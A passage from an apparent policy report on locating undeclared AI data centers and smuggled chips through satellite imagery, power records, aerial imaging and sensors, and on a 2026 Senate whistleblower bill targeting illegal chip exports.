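These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide. There appear to be no published tests against deliberate concealment, which could include generating power on site so that the power company has no record of it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they can't rule it out.

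Combining sources helps, because a building that looks ordinary in satellite images may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. Governments can use satellites without anyone's permission, but they need the power company's cooperation to get its records. Malaysia could provide those records for its own data centers, while China is unlikely to give them to the United States. Aircraft and drones produce sharper images than satellites but need access to the airspace. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment could help confirm an underground site, though only if someone placed them nearby.

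None of these methods can identify the chips inside a building. A satellite image of a large Chinese data center can't show whether it contains smuggled B200s, licensed H200s or Chinese chips. Officials would need purchase records or an informant to find out.

In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a program at BIS to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). An employee could tell officials who is using the chips as well as where they are. Smaller sites have fewer employees who might report, and workers in China would take a serious risk by contacting a US agency, so the program is more likely to produce leads in the United States and the transit countries than in China.
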